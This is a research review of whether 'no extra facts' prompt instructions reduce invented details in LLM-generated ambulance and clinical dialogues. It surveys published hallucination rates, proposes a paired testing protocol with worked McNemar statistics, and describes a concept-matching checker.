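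The difference in units can't fully explain the discrepancy, however. The full pipeline left about one ungrounded utterance per dialogue, but 8.94% of its concepts had no match. If that utterance held one unsupported concept, the dialogue would contain only about eleven distinct concepts (1/0.0894), which is implausibly few for 114 utterances. A dialogue with 40 concepts would have three or four unmatched ones, and these are unlikely to all be in the same utterance because the pipeline's prompts ask for one sentence per turn.

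The more likely explanation is that the two measures use different standards of support. An utterance could pass if its claims were "reasonably inferable" from the record, but a concept had to appear there in the same or equivalent words. The groundedness instructions also focus on key concepts and claims, so a reviewer could skip a minor detail. A remark that the chest-pain patient's pulse is fast could therefore pass as an utterance but fail as a concept.

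Fatigue could also have made the reviewer more lenient. At average lengths, the four sets of dialogues contain about 17,800 utterances, and the reviewer had to answer several yes-or-no questions about each. LLM judges, which scored the full dataset, put the pipeline's groundedness at 92.83%, or about eight ungrounded utterances per dialogue instead of one. For the plain prompt, their score of 75.85% was closer to the human reviewer's.

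The plain prompt's dialogues contained extra content, but the reviewer judged only 45% of their utterances realistic, compared with 98% for the full pipeline. Aiming for realism may still encourage invention, as the previous section described, but the most faithful dialogues in this study were also the most natural.

### A plan is not a dialogue

The single-pass plans written from hand-checked concepts have the highest precision in the study, at 98.41%. Ge and colleagues ran this test to separate the model's mistakes from those of the program that normally extracts the concepts. They conclude that the model invents little when planning but leaves out a fair amount, since the plans' recall was only 71.68%.

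A plan is a list of steps, each with a topic, a narrower purpose (such as checking the airway) and evidence that the prompt requires the model to copy word for word from the ePCR. Copying leaves little room for added facts. In the chest-pain case, a step labelled "allergies" contains no claim about the patient, but when a medic asks about allergies in the dialogue, the patient has to answer, and that answer can add a fact. The 98.41% should therefore not be read as the precision that dialogue could reach if the extraction were perfect.

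The recall figure is more informative. The prompt gave the model a correct list of concepts and told it to include them all, but the plans still left out 28%. That is hardly better than the 31% missing from dialogues written with the step-by-step prompt and rules, where the model had to find the concepts itself. The finished dialogues from the full pipeline left out 17%, probably because the pipeline reports missing concepts and prompts the model to try again.

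This failure concerns omissions, and a model that leaves out required facts could still be good at not adding any. But the researchers gave a plain instruction about content, supplied everything needed to follow it, and could measure how far the model fell short.

### No version without the instruction

Measuring the effect of "no extra facts" would require dialogues written from the same records by the same model, with and without the instruction. The plain prompt's precision was 67.69% with the instruction, but the study doesn't show what it would have been without it. The instruction could have raised precision from, say, 50%, a gain of nearly 18 points, or left it at about 68%.

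A proper control for the "no extra facts" restriction would have to remove every statement of it from the single prompts, not just that phrase. The system message already requires a conversation "grounded only in the provided ePCR", and the user message includes "strictly from this ePCR" before the ban on extra facts.

NoteChat can't serve as the missing control either. In the original version, Wang and colleagues tell the patient to stay completely aligned with the clinical note and forbid the physician to add treatments that are not in it. The full pipeline is also restricted to facts from the ePCR. Any effect of how a grounding instruction is worded therefore can't be separated from the effects of the other differences between the pipeline and the single prompts.

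The step-by-step prompt differs from the plain prompt in both the request for reasoning and the example conversation. The pipeline adds examples, rules, a fixed order of topics, separate calls for planning and editing, and repeated checks against the record, so the 23-point gain in precision reflects all of these changes together. The researchers also tested the pipeline with some parts removed, which helps show how much each part contributed, but every version they compared kept some form of grounding instruction.

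## Testing whether a grounding instruction works

The comparison missing from the ambulance study requires only a second run of the generator without the grounding instruction and someone to grade the results. If the records, the model, its settings and the rest of the prompt stay the same, any consistent difference in added facts comes from the instruction. Searches of the medical and computing literature found no study that makes this comparison for dialogues written from records. The searches were not exhaustive, so one may exist.

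Researchers who build these generators usually test parts other than the grounding instruction, as Ge and colleagues did. *MedSynth* (2025) tests a generator of paired notes and dialogues by removing one component or swapping the underlying model. *Synthetic Patient-Physician Dialogue Generation from Clinical Notes Using LLM* (2024) scores factuality by concept recall alone, so added facts don't lower a dialogue's score.

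The remaining evidence is indirect. Some tests of patient simulators change the instruction along with something else, while a few studies of question answering and booking assistants change only the prompt.

### Tests on patient simulators

In *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a patient simulator on DeepSeek-V3 in three configurations. The hallucination rate was 0.129 with a basic prompt and 0.076 when the prompt required answers based strictly on the record. It fell to 0.049 when a program also caught answers that conflicted with the record and sent back a correction.

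The instruction may not explain the whole drop from 0.129 to 0.076, because the researchers also split the record into short separate facts at that step, which could have helped by itself. The strict prompt also let the simulator give any plausible answer that didn't contradict the record when the doctor asked about a detail missing from it. A patient with a blank allergy field could therefore claim a penicillin allergy without breaking the rules. If the grading followed the same rule, the rates mostly measure contradictions and are weak evidence about added facts.

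*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) found a hallucination rate of 24.2% for an uncontrolled patient simulator run by Llama-3.1-70B. A prompt that checked the simulator's replies lowered the rate to 17.8%, and a fuller check against the patient's record and a medical database lowered it to 6.7%. The 17.8% figure measures the effect of checking replies after the model has written them, so it doesn't measure the effect of a grounding instruction, which acts while the model is writing.

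### Tests that change only the prompt

The controlled evidence comes from tasks in which a model answers a question or writes a single reply. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) planted invented facts in long texts based on Honoré de Balzac's novels and gave four models 30-question quizzes. Some questions asked for a planted fact, some required an inference from the facts, and some had no answer in the text. The standard prompt already told the model to infer answers "without adding new assumptions". The stricter prompt added a fixed reply for missing information, "Not mentioned in the text or story". It also banned assumptions and told the model, "Don't make it up".

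| Model | Faithfulness | Planted facts found | Correct inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 74.1% → 89.8% | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 86.7% → 91.2% | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 86.5% → 87.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 83.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% |

(Each cell gives the score with the standard prompt, then with the stricter one. A faithfulness of 100% means that the model fabricated no answers.)

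For ChatGPT-5-mini, the extra sentences cut fabricated answers from 25.9% to 10.2%, but the model also missed more of the facts that were in the text. Deepseek improved with almost no increase in missed facts. The other two models barely changed, with Claude-4.5-haiku getting slightly worse. All four are inexpensive models, and newer models perform better, so the individual scores matter less than how much the results differed between models given the same wording.

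ChatGPT-5-mini's score for finding planted facts fell the most, from 89% to 72%, when the text filled its whole context window of 272,000 tokens. Even the shortest texts in its quizzes were about 27,000 tokens, far longer than an ambulance record, so the drop may well be smaller on a one-page record.

A booking assistant is closer to a dialogue generator, because it must write a conversational turn when the data it needs is missing. In *When the Database Fails*, Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026) took opening requests from two collections of service dialogues, MultiWOZ and SGD, and simulated failed database lookups. The database returned nothing, returned the wrong kind of result (such as trains for a hotel request) or reported an error. Six open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters replied under three system prompts.

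| System prompt | Hallucination, MultiWOZ | Hallucination, SGD |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 30.5% | 20.9% |
| Do not hallucinate, and admit failures | 20.6% | 14.0% |
| A procedure for each type of failure, with a ban on fabricated details | 15.3% | 12.2% |

The second prompt is the closest in this literature to a "no extra facts" instruction. It cut the average rate by about a third in both collections, and all six models improved. The third prompt did better on average but less reliably. With it, rates ranged from 5.2% for DeepSeek-R1 to 37.0% for Phi-3, both on SGD. Phi-3's rate on SGD had been 32.2% with no special instruction.

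The real hallucination rates are probably higher than reported. The researchers describe them as shares of failed lookups, but the averages match their own breakdown by type of failure only if the denominator also includes successful lookups, which are a quarter of the total. When those are excluded, the MultiWOZ average falls from about 41% without the grounding instruction to 20% with it, the same relative improvement as reported. The program that counted hallucinations also matched text patterns, so it could have missed unusual inventions.

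In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with an "insufficient information" option. Each question came with a true passage about the wrong year, place or person. On questions the models could answer correctly without a passage, they switched to the passage's wrong answer 29.3% of the time. An instruction to use only evidence that applied to the question lowered this rate to 15.1% and raised abstention from 12.2% to 77.9%. Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the ambulance dialogues, was tested in a compressed version, and its switching rate fell from 24.6% to 9.6%. The instruction also banned outside knowledge and told the models what to do when passages conflicted, so it is unclear which clause caused the changes.

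*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) is the smallest of the studies and reports the largest effects. Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, 40 of which they should have declined to answer. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut hallucination from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o-mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. In a separate test of 100 questions with no supporting text, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o declined every question, but GPT-3.5-turbo still answered 38.

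Medical Economics (2025) reported a test in which users' questions contained a fabricated medical detail. On average, models accepted or elaborated on the detail 66% of the time without a cautionary prompt and 44% of the time with one. But accepting a false statement from a user is a different failure from inventing a fact to fill a gap.

These results give some reason to expect that "no extra facts" reduces added facts in generated dialogues, though it is harder to say by how much. A model that answers questions can decline, and the strictest prompts in these studies included a set phrase or option for doing so. But a dialogue generator has to write the patient's next line and often another 50 after it, and "no extra facts" doesn't specify what that line should be. So the effect may be smaller in dialogues than in Hintsanen's test.

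### Why omissions need their own count

An instruction can reduce added facts by making the model say less. Suppose the generator responds to "no extra facts" with a chest-pain dialogue that mentions only the patient's age, his chest pain and the aspirin. Concept precision is 3/3, or 100%, but recall is 3/10, or 30%, so reporting only precision would make the instruction look successful.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the equivalent problem in question answering "Faithfulness Masking": a model that refuses every question gets a perfect faithfulness score. Something close to this happened in one of their tests, where the planted facts were clustered in the middle of a text of maximum length. With the standard prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini found 60% of the facts and scored 80% for faithfulness. With the stricter prompt it found none of them and scored 100%. (Each of these scores rests on about ten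 questions.)

A grounding instruction can cause wrong answers as well as refusals, so a test that counts only refusals can miss some of the harm. When Wang, Chu and colleagues supplied the correct passage, their instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%, but abstention rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. Nearly all of the lost answers were wrong choices. Most of the drop came from the two smallest Qwen models, which chose the correct answer 78% and 81% of the time under the instruction, compared with 99% for Qwen3-32B. The smaller models may have had trouble with the long instruction.

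A study can easily fail to measure how often a grounding instruction makes a model decline questions it should answer. In Hintsanen's test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of ten such questions. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the test measures the instruction's benefit much more precisely than this drawback.

In a dialogue, a fact can go missing because nobody raises the topic, because the patient doesn't know the answer or because the patient denies it. In an example from *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), the patient's script says his mother had a heart attack at 56, but when the doctor asks about heart problems in the family, he says there are none. The study classes this as an omission. It is also a contradiction, and a worse error for a diagnosis model than not mentioning the heart attack would have been.

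A test can count both the facts a model wrongly withholds and those it adds. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, investigators asked 547 questions of a model that answered from written cases. Four times, it wrongly replied that information was unavailable, including a ketone level and an electrocardiogram. It used content from outside the script 79 times (14.4%), although the investigators judged none of this content inappropriate. Together, the counts show that this model filled gaps more often than it withheld facts.

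A developer who automates the grading needs to be especially careful about omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight LLM judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one clean and one with an error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Such a judge could correctly report that an instruction reduced added facts but miss that it also made the model leave out facts it should have kept.

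### A protocol for developers

Since the effect of an instruction varies so much between models, a developer needs to test it on the generator that will produce the training data. The test can follow the design of *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, which compares six input conditions using the same cases, questions, model, settings and scoring. It measures both fidelity to the case and coverage of it. Its weakness is its small sample of five cases. The protocol below assumes 200 records.

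The comparison prompt must omit the grounding instruction and, unlike the ambulance prompts, must not restrict the facts anywhere else. It also must not explicitly permit extra facts. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) uses a prompt for turning a note into a dialogue with Gemini Pro that includes the words "You may expand details", for realism. Comparing a "no extra facts" prompt with that one would combine the effect of the ban with the effect of the permission. A permissive prompt is worth including as a third condition.

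**Length.** The developer should run each version of the prompt once with no length requirement and once with the minimum length they intend to use. The invented averages below show why.

| Added facts per dialogue | No length requirement | At least 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| With the instruction | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Here the instruction prevents two added facts per dialogue when the model chooses the length, but only one when the prompt requires at least 100 sentences. A developer who saw only the right-hand column might think the instruction was weak and rewrite it, when dropping the minimum length would help more.

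The most direct way to test whether the model invents facts is to remove something from the record and see whether the model supplies it. For example, the developer picks records with the allergy field filled in, then generates one dialogue from the full record and another from a copy without that field. The developer also has to remove any mention of allergies from the medic's free-text note in the copy.

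| What the dialogue contains | Field present | Field deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded value | Correct | Added fact |
| A different value | Contradiction | Added fact |
| "I don't know" | Omission | No added fact |
| Nothing on the topic | Omission | No added fact |

The top right cell needs careful interpretation because a model can match the deleted value by chance. Many patients have no drug allergies, so a model that always writes "no allergies" will often match. The statement is still an added fact, because the value was missing from the model's input. Chance matches are rarer for fields with a wider range of answers, such as the time of the last meal.

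A good instruction moves dialogues out of the top two rows when the field is missing and keeps them in the first row when it is present. A bad instruction makes the patient say "I don't know" even when the field is present.

The developer can also vary how the script marks missing facts. The patient script in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) has separate labels for facts the patient doesn't know, facts the patient is unsure about and symptoms the patient doesn't have. A fourth label, "unknown to the transcript", means the model should make something up. Redefining this label as "leave this open" would let the developer test whether marking each missing fact works better than one general ban on making things up.

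A harder version uses a false premise. *MentalHospital* (2026) describes testing a simulated psychiatric patient with questions that assume something absent from the record. In a generated dialogue, the model also writes the questions, so the developer would have to put a false-premise question in the prompt, for instance by requiring the medic to ask the chest-pain patient when his arm started hurting. The patient should say that it doesn't hurt or that he hasn't noticed any pain there. If the record doesn't mention the arm, a denial is strictly also an added fact, so the developer has to decide in advance whether to accept it.

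Testing one wording of the instruction shows only how well that wording works, so it makes sense to try at least three versions, such as a short ban, a ban that names the forbidden items, and a ban that also explains what the patient should say when the record is silent. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues combined both kinds of detail in their longest prompt, which tells the model how to reply to each type of failure and includes the line "NEVER fabricate a booking reference, venue name, or confirmation detail". Phi-3 did poorly with that prompt, which suggests that more detail doesn't always help. The best wording's score will be partly luck, so a developer who adopts it needs to test it again on fresh records.

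**Repeated samples.** Most generators choose words partly at random, and the same prompt can produce a clean dialogue on one run and a penicillin allergy on the next. Generating several dialogues per record in each condition averages out some of this noise. It doesn't replace having more records. With n records and k dialogues per record in each condition, the variance of the average effect is roughly

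(V₁ + V₂/k) / n

where V₁ is the variation in the true effect from record to record and V₂ is the variation from random sampling. A larger k shrinks only the second term, but a larger n shrinks both. Five dialogues from each of 40 records are therefore less informative than one from each of 200, even though the number of dialogues is the same.

**Blind grading.** Graders should see the record and the dialogue but not the prompt, with the conditions in random order. They also need a written list of permitted inventions before they start, or they may become stricter or more lenient as they go. In the booking study, nine people graded 60 replies without knowing the prompt or type of failure behind each one. Blinding won't be perfect for dialogues, since a patient who keeps saying "I don't know" reveals the condition.

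For every dialogue, the graders record the number of added facts, contradictions and omissions. They should also record its length, because an instruction that shortens the dialogue gives the model fewer chances to make errors.

### Analysing the results

Suppose a developer generates one dialogue with the instruction and one without it from each of 200 records. A dialogue is "clean" if it has no added facts and no contradictions. These invented results count records:

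| | Clean without the instruction | Not clean without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean with the instruction** | 30 | 40 |
| **Not clean with the instruction** | 18 | 112 |

With the instruction, 70 of the 200 dialogues are clean (35%), compared with 48 without it (24%).

The 142 records in which both dialogues had the same result say nothing about which prompt is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 58 records in which the results differ. If the instruction had no effect, about half of those 58 should favour each prompt. In fact 40 favour the instruction and 18 favour its absence. The test statistic is

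(40 − 18)² / (40 + 18) = 22² / 58 = 8.34

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. A gap this large would turn up about four times in a thousand if the instruction did nothing. (An exact calculation, which is safer when few records differ, gives about 0.005.)

Some records are easy to turn into a clean dialogue and others are nearly impossible. Comparing the two dialogues made from the same record removes that variation. A test that treated the two sets of dialogues as unrelated would leave it in, comparing 70 out of 200 with 48 out of 200 and giving a p-value of about 0.016.

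A p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, which here is a difference of 11 percentage points (22/200), with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 18 points. The instruction almost certainly helps, but the benefit could be modest, and 65% of the dialogues written with it still contain an error.

The number of records also limits what a test can detect. With the same proportions but only 43 records, the size of the hand-checked ambulance sample, the statistic would be about 1.8 and the p-value about 0.18, so an instruction with the same effect would appear to have failed.

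McNemar's test can also expose a reporting error. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues used the exact form of the test and reported p < 0.001 for every model. On SGD, however, the hallucination rate for Gemma-2 fell only from 7.2% to 5.8% of 400 replies, a net change of about six. With a net change of six, the p-value would be at least 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, even if no replies got worse. The average improvement over the six models is much larger, but the evidence for Gemma-2 is weak.

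If the developer has several dialogues per record, the simple form of McNemar's test does not apply, because dialogues from the same record are not independent. The developer can instead calculate the share of clean dialogues for each record in each condition, take the difference between conditions, and repeatedly resample whole records to get a confidence interval. The same method works for the number of added facts per dialogue, which is often more informative because a dialogue with one added fact and a dialogue with six both count as "not clean".

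Omissions need the same paired analysis. Suppose each of the 200 records contains ten facts, and the dialogues omit an average of 2.1 without the instruction and 2.6 with it. If the differences between the paired dialogues have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√200, or 0.14, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8 extra omissions per dialogue. The instruction then produces 22 more clean dialogues but about 100 more omitted facts. A developer training a diagnosis model might accept that if most of the omitted facts are minor. For a model that learns to fill in records from conversations, each omitted fact means the target form contains another entry that nobody mentioned in the dialogue.

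## Measured rates in other clinical and emergency generators

Most other published error rates come from patient simulators. These rates range from under 1% to about 8%, depending on the study and what it counts. Researchers who generate whole dialogues or simulate emergency calls have tended to measure other things, such as realism or how much of the source data appears in the dialogue. None of the five such projects described below gives a rate of added facts.

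### Patient simulators

Shawon and colleagues have the largest sample, with patient profiles drawn from US health records. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 8,210 medical concepts that GPT-4.1 expressed across 500 conversations. It rated 96.6% as accurate, 1.1% as misstated and 2.3% as unsupported by the profile.

The 2.3% rate depends heavily on the mix of personas. Distracted patients with ordinary health literacy produced about 99 of the roughly 189 unsupported concepts, but only 12% of all concepts. Without them, the rate would be about 1.2%.

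People also checked 100 of the conversations, which had 1,786 annotated concepts. The human count of unsupported items was about 6% and the judge's was about 4%, so this subset probably had more unsupported content than the full set. Some of the additions seem to have ended up in the medical histories that the antidepressant program compiled. It recorded 151 concepts that were not in the patients' profiles, including 84 medications.

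*MIND* (2026) comes closest to giving a rate of added facts per turn. It describes an AI system for psychiatric consultations and two patient simulators, which appear to run on the open-weight model Qwen3. The patient profiles forbid symptoms they do not list, but an automatic audit of all the simulators' turns found an unsupported symptom rate of 3.1% for one simulator and 5.4% for the other. These rates would not include an invented drug or family illness.

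*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI doctors on cases from real general-practice records, with GPT-4o-mini playing the patient. Two senior physicians read 32 complete interactions and judged 96.9% of patient turns consistent with the record. A turn failed if it contained unsupported or contradictory content, and greetings passed automatically.

This figure may not be a share of turns. The audit's three scores were 96.9% for consistency, 93.8% for realism and 87.5% for keeping to the persona, which match 31, 30 and 28 out of 32. Only the persona score was supposed to be based on whole interactions. If Chen and colleagues also pooled the consistency judgements by interaction, one interaction in 32 had an error. A sample that small is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 16%.

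*Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) reports one of the lowest rates. Its simulator, which probably ran on GPT-4o-mini, answered from emergency-department profiles with labelled fields. Three annotators read all 265 of the simulator's turns in 45 dialogues and found that two (0.75%) contradicted the profile. The paper presents this as a measure of fabricated answers, but the annotators may not have counted answers invented for blank fields, because those don't contradict the profile.

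Two physicians who read ten of the dialogues noticed that patients sometimes offered their own diagnosis, such as "it seems related to my previous clot problem". The profile may well have mentioned the clot, but the model could have added the link to the current symptoms.

*TeleMedBench* (2026) also counts contradictions. Its patient simulator uses Gemini-3.8-Flash, a Google model from 2026. A reply is correct if it makes at least one claim that graders can compare with the record and no such claim contradicts the record. Inventing an allergy that the record never mentions would not make a reply wrong, because graders would have nothing to compare it with. Accuracy ranged from 97.89% to 99.54% across three judges, so the strictest judge found over four times as many errors as the most lenient.

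Kesmen and colleagues also used a 2026 model, GPT-5.4-nano, but they say only that it occasionally gave ungrounded answers. The measured rates of unsupported content in these studies therefore come from older models, and newer ones may do better.

| Study | Model playing the patient | What counts as an error | Error rate | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shawon and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Unsupported concept | 2.3% of 8,210 concepts | Claude Opus 4.6 |
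| *MIND* | Probably Qwen3 | Unsupported symptom | 3.1% and 5.4% over all turns | Automatic audit |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Unsupported or contradictory content | 3.1% of turns, from 32 interactions | Two physicians |
| Won and colleagues | Probably GPT-4o-mini | Contradiction | 0.75% of 265 turns | Three annotators |
| *TeleMedBench* | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Contradiction | 0.5% to 2.1% of comparable replies | Three judges |

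Mansouri and colleagues measured hallucination rates of 6.7% for Llama-3.1-70B and 7.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B after a program had checked the models' replies. The simulator corrected 97% of the flagged claims within two attempts, and a cautious stock reply replaced the rest. No flagged claim reached the AI doctor, so the program presumably missed the hallucinations that remained.

### Whole consultations

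GPT-4o wrote all 10,035 dialogues in *MedSynth*, working from clinical notes that it had also written. To assess the dataset, the researchers trained one version of a small Llama model on MedSynth and another on NoteChat. Three LLM judges preferred the MedSynth version's dialogues in 87.5% of comparisons. The figure fell to 55% when both versions were also trained on consultations that people had role-played.

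These preferences can't be converted into an error rate. The judges considered accuracy along with naturalness, completeness and terminology. A dialogue with three added facts could still win if the other had five or sounded stilted. The judges were also grading the trained models' output, so little can be inferred from the results about how many added facts the MedSynth dialogues contain.

The pipeline includes an editing step meant to reduce hallucinations. The editor makes sure that everything in the note appears accurately in the dialogue, and adds small talk. This guards against omissions and distortions, but an invented allergy could pass because the editor isn't told to look for facts in the dialogue that aren't in the note.

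*Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, Mayo Clinic, 2025) evaluates 40 plastic-surgery consultations. ChatGPT 4.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote ten. Three clinically trained raters scored the consultations from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, and the averages were generally above 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a 5 for both realism and medical accuracy.

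The prompt named only the surgical procedure and asked the model to supply a detailed patient and, where appropriate, clinical data. There was no source record to check the added facts against. The medical accuracy score measures whether the medicine is correct, not whether a statement is true of a particular patient. A dialogue based on a patient record could score 5 and still include a penicillin allergy that the record doesn't support.

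The transcripts show what models invent when the details are left open. All 40 patients were women, and the name Maria appeared ten times. Hypertension and diabetes were the most common conditions, with eight patients each. Eleven patients took lisinopril, and three had a penicillin allergy. If models fill gaps in real records the same way, many of the added facts will be common conditions and drugs that reviewers can easily overlook.

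### Ambulance crews and emergency calls

*Generating Synthetic Healthcare Dialogues in Emergency Medicine Using Large Language Models* (Moser, Bender and Sariyar, 2024) describes 100 synthetic conversations between ambulance staff and patients. Zephyr-7b-beta, a small open-weight model, wrote drafts from prompts containing values from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. GPT-4 Turbo then expanded the drafts and translated them into German.

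A program searched the dialogues for the 1,288 inserted values and found 1,206 (94%) in the drafts and 1,116 (87%) in the finished versions. Moser and colleagues call this accuracy, but it is recall in the terms used for the other dialogues. The number of missing values rose from 82 to 172, or from about 0.8 to 1.7 per dialogue. The program may have overlooked some values that GPT-4 Turbo had reworded.

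The search covered only values that the researchers had put in, so it could not detect added facts. The finished dialogues probably contain some added facts, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo in the expansion prompt to add relevant treatments where appropriate.

*Sim911* measures how often simulated 9-1-1 callers give real addresses, using scenarios from 2,641 past calls in Nashville. Google Maps could locate 61% of the addresses from GPT-4o alone and 99% of those from the full system, which retrieves real local addresses and rejects replies containing an address that doesn't exist. The figure fell to 61% when only retrieval was turned off and to 89% when only the checks on replies were turned off. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model real addresses.

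The simulator received the type of incident and a description of the caller, so it could use any real address, even if it differed from the one in the original call. The researchers also left finer details, such as a car's licence plate, out of the comparison because the simulator had never received them. It would have had to make those details up.

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used language models for both the caller and the dispatcher, with patient profiles from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the hospital database. Four physicians assessed 100 simulated calls. The dispatcher contacted the right outside services in 94% of them, gave advice in 91% and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%. The physicians' questionnaire covered the dispatcher's advice and handling of the call, but not whether the caller's statements matched the patient's profile.

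Both speakers could draw on a shared store of facts, which Li and colleagues credit with limiting hallucination. It contains dispatch protocols and general information about each type of emergency, including typical symptoms. This could help the dispatcher give sound advice, but it can't show whether a particular patient has an allergy. It might even lead the caller to report typical symptoms the patient never had.

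### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Annotators in the study by Won and colleagues counted turns that contradicted the profile and found a rate of 0.75%. In the study by Shawon and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 counted concepts that went beyond the profile, and one simulator had a rate of 2.3%. A simulator could add a fact in every turn without contradicting the profile, so the lower rate does not show that the simulator from Won and colleagues adds fewer facts.

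Studies also treat missing information differently. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-Chat as patients, with 600 turns each. Under its rules, a patient must say "don't know" if the medical note doesn't answer a question, but must answer "No" if the doctor asks about a symptom that the note doesn't mention. The chest-pain patient would be right to deny arm pain under these rules, but a strict audit would count the denial as an added fact.

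Even rates that use the same unit may not be comparable. The ambulance study's precision score counts each distinct concept in a dialogue once. Shawon and colleagues graded about 16 concepts per conversation, but their profiles had only about eight features, so they must have counted many facts more than once. Counting each fact once would have left about eight supported concepts per conversation. The average of 0.38 unsupported concepts might not have changed much, since incidental remarks are less likely to recur. The unsupported share would then be 0.38/8.38, or about 4.5%, instead of 2.3%. That is still well below the 9% to 32% of concepts without a match in the ambulance dialogues.

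Small talk raises the consistency score in the audit by Chen and colleagues, just as it raises groundedness scores. It does not affect scores in *TeleMedBench*, which counts a reply as correct only if it contains a claim that graders can compare with the record.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Won and colleagues point out that their simulator only has to look up the answer in a labelled field, which is easier than searching a raw clinical record. A model writing an ambulance scene has to invent both the questions and the answers for several speakers, and keep 100 or more lines consistent with the record and each other. A low error rate in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that the same model could write a long scene without adding facts.

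The simulator's task is harder in one respect, though, because it has to respond to whatever the doctor asks, while a model that writes both sides of a conversation can avoid the subject of allergies. Its error rate therefore depends partly on the doctor, since it has little need to invent anything when the questions are about facts in the profile. *MedRoundsQA* accounts for this by repeating its test with three doctor models. DeepSeek-Chat followed the rules best, or nearly best, with all three.

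A better simulator doesn't necessarily change a test's result. In a separate *MedRoundsQA* experiment with GPT-4o as the doctor, diagnostic accuracy over 100 cases was 30% with DeepSeek-Chat as the patient, 31% with GPT-4o and 29% with Claude. Added facts matter more in training data, because a second model may learn from each one.

### From turns to dialogues

A low error rate per turn can still leave most long dialogues with an added fact. If a share p of turns contain one, and errors occur independently, the probability that a dialogue of n turns is clean is

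(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2% and n = 100, this is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The table applies the same formula to some of the measured rates. Six turns is roughly the average length of the dialogues that Won and colleagues audited.

| Turns with an error | Clean dialogues, 6 turns | Clean dialogues, 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 96% | 47% |
| 2% | 89% | 13% |
| 3.1% | 83% | 4% |
| 5.4% | 72% | 0.4% |

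The right-hand column is only an illustration, because it assumes that a rate from short interviews would stay the same over 100 turns. The 0.75% row covers only contradictions.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Once the chest-pain patient has mentioned a penicillin allergy, the medic may ask what happens when he takes it, and the answer adds another fact. Some personas also produce far more errors than others. Suppose a fifth of patients make an error in 10% of their turns and the rest make none. The average is still 2%, but the share of clean 100-turn dialogues is

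0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

In both cases, the average dialogue has two turns with errors. But a developer who discards every dialogue with an error would lose 87% of them if the errors were independent and only 20% if they were concentrated in this way. The average error rate per turn is therefore not enough to plan a dataset, and an audit should also report how many dialogues had no errors.

If errors are independent, 90% of 100-turn dialogues will be error-free only if no more than about 0.1% of turns contain an error. To confirm a rate that low, reviewers would need to read about 3,000 turns without finding an error, because the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 3/n when n independent turns contain no errors. Even if all 265 turns in the audit by Won and colleagues had been error-free, the true rate could still have been about 1.1%, and at that rate only about a third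 of 100-turn dialogues would be error-free.

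## Checking a dialogue by matching concepts and values

Ge and colleagues had thousands of ambulance dialogues to check, far more than one emergency professional could read, so they wrote a program that lists the medical concepts in the source record and in the dialogue, then compares the two lists. The program is cheap to run and always gives the same result for the same text, but judging by the error rates they measured, it probably catches only about half of the added facts. It also compares the names of concepts rather than their values, so it can miss a wrong pulse or dose. A separate check on numbers, dates, codes and drug names can catch many of those errors.

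### How the concept checker works

The program works in four steps:

1. It extracts concepts from the record and the dialogue. For the form fields in the record it uses regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text of a known shape. For free text it uses MedSpaCy, a toolkit for clinical language, together with QuickUMLS, which looks up phrases in a very large medical vocabulary (the UMLS) and tolerates small differences in wording.
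2. It pairs concepts that are identical strings.
3. It compares the remaining concepts by meaning. GatorTron, a language model trained on clinical text, turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program pairs two concepts if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.
4. It labels any concept left over from the record as missing and any left over from the dialogue as hallucinated.

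For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

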